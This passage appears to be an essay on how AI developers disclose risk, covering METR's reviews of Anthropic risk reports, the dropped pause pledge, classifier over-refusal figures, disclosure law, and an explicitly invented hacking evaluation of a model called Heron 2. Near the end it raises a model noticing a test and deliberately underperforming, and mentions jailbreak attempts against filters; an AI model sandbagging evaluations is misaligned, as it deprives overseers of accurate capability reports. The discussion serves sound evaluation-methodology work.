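Critics could also test the data METR was able to publish. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that one of the models on METR's chart came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he put the acceleration at about 1.4 times. Rodriguez calls this the strongest objection she has seen. She also cites a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who said that the benchmark scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic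 had not redacted. Ord may have refuted the published argument, but outsiders cannot tell whether his objection affects the redacted one.

The other sections of the August report got uneven scrutiny. METR had weeks of access to internal data to review the section on the pace of research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section, where Anthropic had worsened its own rating, but worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though the reviewers state that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a reader can't know whether Anthropic would have treated a harsher one the same way.

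Outside review can still show that a conclusion lacks support, even when the reviewer doesn't think the conclusion is wrong. In May, METR (2026) found that the corresponding section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions badly. Anthropic had given METR a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, as METR explains in a later version. Someone with only the public text would have struggled to make half of these criticisms.

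### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing alone unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it publishes risk reports and a safety roadmap with its goals and specific plans for reducing risk.

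Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the others would carry on and those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that halting the company's model training would not help anyone.

This is a tragic trade-off in Tetlock's sense, since Anthropic claims to be setting one risk to human life against another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe next year and its rivals' models carry 2%. A pause removes the 1%, but rivals may become bolder in response. The pause lowers the total risk if the rivals' risk rises to 2.5%, but increases it if theirs rises to 3.5%. A critic can therefore follow the argument but can't check it without an estimate of how rivals would react. Anthropic also earns money by continuing,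 which is a reason to ask for that estimate.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that without a fixed point at which the company has to stop, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. His concern looks stronger after November. Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for faster research, but according to Rodriguez, the filing said only that the company was evaluating the implications.

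In Anthropic's defence, it withdrew the promise openly before it had to break it, and gave its reasons. Keeping the promise on paper and quietly finding that no model ever triggered it would have been harder to criticise but less honest. The new policy also answers one accusation of hypocrisy. Opponents quote Dario Amodei's September call for the AI industry to slow down alongside METR's later report that his own company was speeding up. Amodei was asking everyone to slow down at once, and Anthropic had openly said in February that it was unwilling to stop on its own. People can still object to that position.

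### Refusing criminals and refusing customers

When developers make a filter stricter, it stops more criminals but also turns away more students, doctors and security engineers. If a developer reports only how many attacks the filter stopped, readers can't tell how many legitimate users it turned away.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports both the remaining risk and the drawbacks of filters meant to block requests for help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. The researchers generated 10,000 attempts to get around the safeguards, of which 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters also refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of ordinary conversations, a difference that could have been due to chance, and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

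Readers can use those three numbers to decide whether they disagree with the developer. If the 0.38% holds in general, the filters refuse 3,800 more conversations in every million, which some readers may accept in exchange for stopping most attacks. But an average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that one conversation in a hundred comes from a biologist and that all the extra refusals fall on biologists. Then the filters block another 38% of biologists' conversations, which makes the tool far less useful to them than to other users. A developer should report refusals separately for the professions most likely to be refused by mistake.

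OpenAI faced the same choice over hacking in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra after rating it Critical for cyber capability. The company's 2025 safety framework uses that rating for, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Defenders want that ability as much as criminals do, so a developer can restrict access instead of withholding the model. To check the restrictions, a critic would need to know how the company vets the people it admits, how many honest defenders it turns away, and how often outsiders get past the limits. The rating doesn't include this information because it describes what the model can do. A table like the earlier one of repaired and exploited flaws would be more useful to the critic, even if it gave wide ranges.

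### What the law asks developers to admit

California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

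The exception protects honest mistakes, so a developer faces little legal risk for publishing an estimate that turns out to be wrong. It probably protects narrow wording as well. If anyone challenged "not yet by a factor of 2" under this law, Anthropic could answer that its central estimate was below two. A company can also reduce its legal risk by making fewer precise claims, since a vague one such as "we take this risk seriously" is very hard to prove false. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and to say how far outside evaluators were involved.

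The law's rule on redactions helps critics more. A developer may cut trade secrets and security details from the documents the law requires, but it must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as it can without revealing them. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later compare the two versions. The rule resembles what Liam Byrne's committee asked Anthropic for.

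Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In a model report, signatories must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, state their safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They must also describe how they made the decision and whether outsiders contributed. An author could use this list as a template for disclosing trade-offs. However, the report goes to the EU's AI Office, and signatories have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

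Reporting privately to officials probably makes developers more candid, because a company can admit a thin safety margin without the admission becoming public. But the public then has to rely on the official's judgement, much as readers of METR's redacted assessment have to rely on METR's.

The plainest statement of all, Anthropic's announcement in a prospectus that it had met its threshold, seems to be a result of American securities law. People who buy newly issued shares can sue the company over a materially untrue statement in its registration documents, or over an omission that makes a statement misleading, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Under a rule like that, printing "not yet by a factor of 2" without the private doubts would be riskier. I can't show that this is why Anthropic made the announcement, but the rule gave it a reason to. The same law also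 encourages companies to warn about everything, and a real warning is easy to miss among 93 pages of risks.

*Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, proposes going further, following the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. That act requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting, and many public companies must also have an independent auditor verify them. The article would extend this idea to the most important AI safety controls. Such an auditor could have sampled contractors' conversations and might have noticed within weeks, instead of after eleven months, that the bioweapon filters were off. The auditor would have been much less useful for deciding whether AI had doubled the pace of research, because auditors need an agreed way to measure something before they can certify the result.

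## A worked example: one test result written to resist misquotation

Everything about the following test is invented, including the models, the developer and the scores. The statistical guidance is real.

A developer asks outside evaluators whether its new model, Heron 2, could break into company networks. The evaluators give it 60 tasks, each on a separate practice network that nobody defends, and allow ten attempts at each task. Under the developer's safety rules, a model that solves 40% of the tasks reaches the danger threshold, but the rules don't specify how many attempts it gets. The evaluators also have scores for the previous model, Heron 1, from an earlier test with one attempt per task.

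| | Heron 1, one attempt | Heron 2, one attempt | Heron 2, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 27 of 60 |
| Score | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| 95% interval | 12% to 32% | 20% to 43% | 33% to 58% |

The ten attempts include the first, so the 27 tasks include the 18. On first attempts, Heron 2 solved nine tasks that Heron 1 had failed and failed three that Heron 1 had solved.

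### The arithmetic

A score can describe how the model did on these 60 tasks or predict how it would do on others like them. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces its 2026 guidance on statistical models for AI tests, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy, and explains that they need different intervals. The table's intervals are for generalized accuracy and assume that the 60 networks are a fair sample of undefended networks.

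They come from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If *p* is the score, *n* the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 18 out of 60, this gives

(0.332 ± 0.120) / 1.064 = 0.199 to 0.425

The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 18% to 42%, so the choice hardly matters here. It would matter a great deal if Heron 2 had solved nothing, because the familiar formula would give 0% to 0%, as if the model could never succeed, while Wilson's would give 0% to 6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared such methods on 80,000 simulated test results. With 100 questions, the familiar 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests, while Wilson's did well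 throughout.

To compare the two models, the evaluators should use the fact that both attempted the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference task by task. Here it is +1 for nine tasks, −1 for three and 0 for the other 48, so the average is 6/60, or 10 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move that average, is

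√((9 × 0.9² + 3 × 1.1² + 48 × 0.1²) / (60 × 59)) = 0.057

and the interval is 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.057, or about −1 to +21 points. If the evaluators ignored the pairing, it would run from −5 to +25. Bowyer and colleagues found that paired intervals of this kind are also too narrow on small tests, so it is worth checking the result another way. If the models were equally good, each of the 12 tasks on which they differed would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as nine to three would happen about 15% of the time. The improvement may be real, but a careful author wouldn't build a headline on it.

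Some of that difference may also arise because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, warns that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Ten attempts at each of the 60 tasks make 600 attempts, but ten attempts at one network provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten networks. *EpiBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in biology, calculates its intervals over tasks for this reason. Suppose 180 of the 600 attempts succeeded, spread over 27 tasks. Putting *n* = 600 into Wilson's formula gives 26% to 34%, well below the threshold, but the correct margin of error would be two to three times as wide. The evaluators would also have to adjust for related tasks if they had written, say, five for each of 12 networks. Miller found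 that such an adjustment tripled the standard error on one real reading test.

### Three true quotations

A hurried author might write: "Heron 2 solved 30% of the tasks, up from 20% for Heron 1. The threshold is 40%." Both sentences are accurate, but readers can take three misleading quotations from them.

The developer's sales staff could quote the sentence "Heron 2 fails 70% of hacking tasks" to make the model seem safe. The figure is accurate for first attempts, where the model failed 42 of 60 tasks, but the failure rate fell to 55% when it had ten attempts. The 42 failures also aren't reassuring, because the model could still do harm with the skills it used to complete the other 18 tasks.

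A campaigner would prefer "Dangerous capability up 50%". Going from 12 to 18 is a 50% increase, but many readers will imagine a rise of 50 percentage points rather than ten. The quotation also presents six extra tasks, which could be due to chance, as a general increase in capability.

Of the three, "below the threshold" is the most useful to a developer that wants to launch. The score of 30% is below 40%, but the interval extends to 43%, and with ten attempts the score is above the threshold. That interval also includes 40%, so the evaluators can't say the threshold was crossed either.

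The number of attempts should depend on what the test is for. *Claw-Eval* (2026) defines two measures for repeated attempts: the share of tasks a model solves at least once, and the share it solves every time. A company choosing an assistant wants one that succeeds every time, but a criminal who can easily retry, and can tell when he has got in, needs only one success. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Ten attempts are therefore a better guide than one to what a patient criminal could do, though one may be better where the first failure sets off an alarm. The developer should have chosen the number of attempts before anyone saw a score.

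### Rewriting the finding

The evaluators should start with the sentence that they most expect others to quote, and put the number, comparison, uncertainty and condition into it:

> On undefended practice networks, Heron 2 solved 18 of 60 break-in tasks when given one attempt at each (30%, 95% interval 20% to 43%; Heron 1 solved 12) and 27 when given ten attempts at each (45%, 33% to 58%), so we cannot tell whether it has reached the 40% threshold.

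The sentence is clumsy, and newspapers are unlikely to print it whole, so the evaluators should also write the headline they want: "Testers can't tell whether Heron 2 has reached its hacking threshold". Press offices that did this in the trial of health news got somewhat more accurate headlines.

"Cannot tell" is a proper verdict. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audits whether automatic decision rules keep to a promised error rate. It labels a result kept or broken only when the whole interval lies on one side of the limit, and undetermined otherwise. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy and requires a score of 95%, reached an undecided verdict on GPT-6 Astra Pro. The model answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, but the interval ran from 87.1% to 96.0%, which includes the required score. An earlier version had reported that the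 best models measurably failed, and the later one withdrew that finding.

The evaluators then state what they had decided beforehand:

> Before the test, we fixed the 60 tasks, how they would be marked and the 40% threshold. Neither we nor the developer decided in advance how many attempts would count. We had tried six prompts on eight other tasks and chosen the prompt that worked best.

The sentence about prompts discloses how many versions the researchers tried, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) advises. Trying several is normal, but readers need to know the number because someone could have picked the prompt that gave the answer they wanted.

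If the evaluators chose ten attempts now and announced that the score is over the threshold, nobody could be sure why they chose ten, because they already know which choice gives which score. *AusClinBench* has a similar problem because it changed its level from 90% to 95% after some of the results were known, but it discloses the change, and its verdict is the same at either level. Evaluators can still set the number of attempts in advance for the next model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its data, settings and thresholds on 25 March 2026 and then tested six models released afterwards, so nobody could have adjusted the plan to suit those models' results. Reuel and colleagues also want such a plan to be public and to include the claims that the evaluators intend to make.

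Next comes a list of what readers may and may not conclude.

| The test supports this | The test does not support this |
|---|---|
| Heron 2 broke into 27 of the 60 practice networks at least once | Heron 2 can break into 45% of company networks |
| On first attempts, it solved six more of these tasks than Heron 1 | Heron 2 is 50% better at hacking |
| Heron 2 solved more tasks when it could retry | Heron 2 has improved by 15 tasks since Heron 1 |
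| The result is too uncertain to place it above or below 40% | Heron 2 is safe, or Heron 2 is dangerous |

The third row on the right is there because someone may compare the 27 with the 12. That comparison is wrong because Heron 1 never had ten attempts.

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments in early 2026 on draft guidance that covers analysis and reporting as well as testing. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supported the draft's practice of reporting qualified claims and asked NIST to add that a single run does not establish a reliable capability. Its main concern was people who want to use AI agents. When the ability is dangerous, an author also has to say that an unreliable model can still do harm.

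The evaluators should also name the strongest rival explanation, meaning the one most likely to overturn their finding and not the one that is easiest to dismiss. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists several candidates, such as a model that finds answer files left in the test environment, or a provider that runs a weaker copy of the model than the evaluators think. For Heron 2, the strongest is memory:

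> Solutions to 14 of the 60 tasks appeared online after the developer trained Heron 1. First-attempt successes rose from three to seven on those 14 tasks, but only from nine to 11 on the other 46. Heron 2 may have memorised some solutions.

The developer will seize on this, so its response belongs in the report, along with the evaluators' answer, as in a government audit:

> Developer: Without the 14 published tasks, Heron 2 solved 11 of 46 (24%, interval 14% to 38%), which is below the threshold.
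>
> Evaluators: That is correct for one attempt. With ten attempts it solved 18 of 46 (39%, interval 26% to 54%), and that result is still undecided. Nobody proposed leaving these tasks out before the results were known.

The developer has a good point here, and the evaluators lose nothing by conceding the part that is correct.

### What would change the verdict

Readers will want to know how much more testing would give a clear answer. If a model keeps scoring *p* and the threshold is *t*, the number of tasks needed to put the whole Wilson interval on one side is roughly

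*n* = *z*² × *t*(1 − *t*) / (*p* − *t*)²

For a score of 45%, that is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.05², or about 370 tasks. *AusClinBench* gives a similar number, about 350, for settling its own verdict. But for Heron 2's one-attempt score of 30%, about 93 tasks would be enough. A developer could therefore get a clear "below the threshold" for one attempt by adding only 33 tasks, without running the 310 extra tasks needed to settle the less flattering measure. This is another reason to fix the number of attempts first.

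Even 370 tasks may not be enough, because the score will move a little in a new test. If Heron 2's true rate is 45%, a test of that size has only an even chance of showing that it is above 40%. For an 80% chance, the evaluators would need about 760 tasks. Tasks like these are expensive to write, so they may have to accept another undecided result and should say what would follow from it:

> By 1 June we will test Heron 2 once on 370 new tasks, with ten attempts at each. We will report that the model is below the threshold if the whole interval is below 40%, and that it has reached the threshold if the whole interval is above 40%. The developer has agreed to treat the threshold as reached if the result is undecided again.

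The word "once" matters because an evaluator who checks the interval after every few tasks, and stops when it falls on the convenient side, has many chances to get the desired answer by luck. *AusClinBench* acknowledges this weakness in its own rule, which sets no maximum number of questions.

Finally, the evaluators date the text and give it a version number:

> Version 1.1 (1 December 2026) applies to Heron 2 as tested in November, until the developer retrains it or gives it new tools. This version corrects the upper limit for ten attempts from 57% in version 1.0 to 58%. We had nine days to interpret the results before the release decision.

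Stating that staff had nine days to interpret the results before release covers one of the less obvious items on the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues. The correction is trivial, since the unrounded limit is 57.5%, but recording it lets people who quote versions 1.0 and 1.1 see why their figures differ.

### A trade-off statement for the release

The developer decides to release Heron 2 to vetted security teams without waiting for June. The evaluators can't defend that decision on its behalf, and McCaslin and colleagues' checklist has no item on what harm the developer has accepted, so the developer should publish its own short statement next to the finding. The sample statement below uses the invented estimates from the earlier table of release options.

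> We are releasing Heron 2 to vetted security teams, although we cannot show that it is below our danger threshold. Over three months, we expect these teams to repair about 350 flaws that would otherwise stay open. We also expect criminals who get around our vetting to exploit about 15 flaws that they otherwise would not. These are our staff's estimates, and the second figure could be 5 or 50. The harm would fall on companies that criminals attack and on their customers, most of whom have no say in this decision. We will earn money from the release. Opening the model to everyone would have added an estimated 250 repairs and 45 exploited flaws. Keeping it closed would have avoided the risk and given up the repairs. Our chief executive decided this on 28 November, against the advice of our head of security, who wanted to wait for the larger test. We will withdraw the model if we learn of more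 than 35 exploited flaws, one for every ten repairs we expect.

The developer compares harm with harm, which people tolerate better than comparing harm with money. It also admits that it will earn money, since readers would think of that anyway. It doesn't claim to have agonised over the choice. The limit of 35 is a value judgement, and stating it lets readers object if they think one exploited flaw for every ten repairs is too many. The limit is also weaker than it looks, because companies don't always discover that they were attacked, or how.

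### Attacking the new version

A developer's press officer could still write, "Independent testers found no proof that Heron 2 has reached the danger threshold." That is true, but many readers will take it to mean that Heron 2 is safe. The evaluators can reply by quoting the other half of their verdict, that they also found no proof it was below the threshold, but their reply will reach fewer people than the announcement. The claim about 24% is easier to answer because the evaluators' response is printed directly beneath it.

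A regulator who wants to act could quote the 45% as proof that the model crossed the threshold, and the evaluators can answer by pointing to the interval. A regulator who would rather not act could quote "cannot tell" to justify waiting, but only until June. The evaluators have no good answer if the regulator asks why the developer's rules left out the number of attempts, or why the threshold is 40% and not 25%. They can disclose a gap in the rules, but they can't fix it by rewriting the report. The regulator could also point out that the developer released a model without showing that it met the developer's own standard. The evaluators can't rebut that criticism, and shouldn't be able to, because it is accurate.

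A campaigner can still calculate the 50% from 12 and 18, but quoting it is now somewhat risky because anyone who checks will find the correct comparison in the table. "Company expects 15 more hacks and releases AI anyway" is harder to answer. The developer should point out that it leaves out the 350 repairs. But a campaigner who believes that nobody may impose such a risk on strangers hasn't misread anything, and mentioning the repairs won't change her mind.

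She has an even stronger argument if she asks whether Heron 2 noticed the test and held back. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may have noticed a test even if it never says so. The evaluators can read the transcripts and report that they found no such remarks, but they can't promise that the model did its best. This uncertainty affects the failures more than the successes. If the transcripts show that Heron 2 broke into 27 networks and didn't find a file of answers, it was able to break into them, whatever it knew about the test, but nobody can be as sure that it was unable to break into the other 33.
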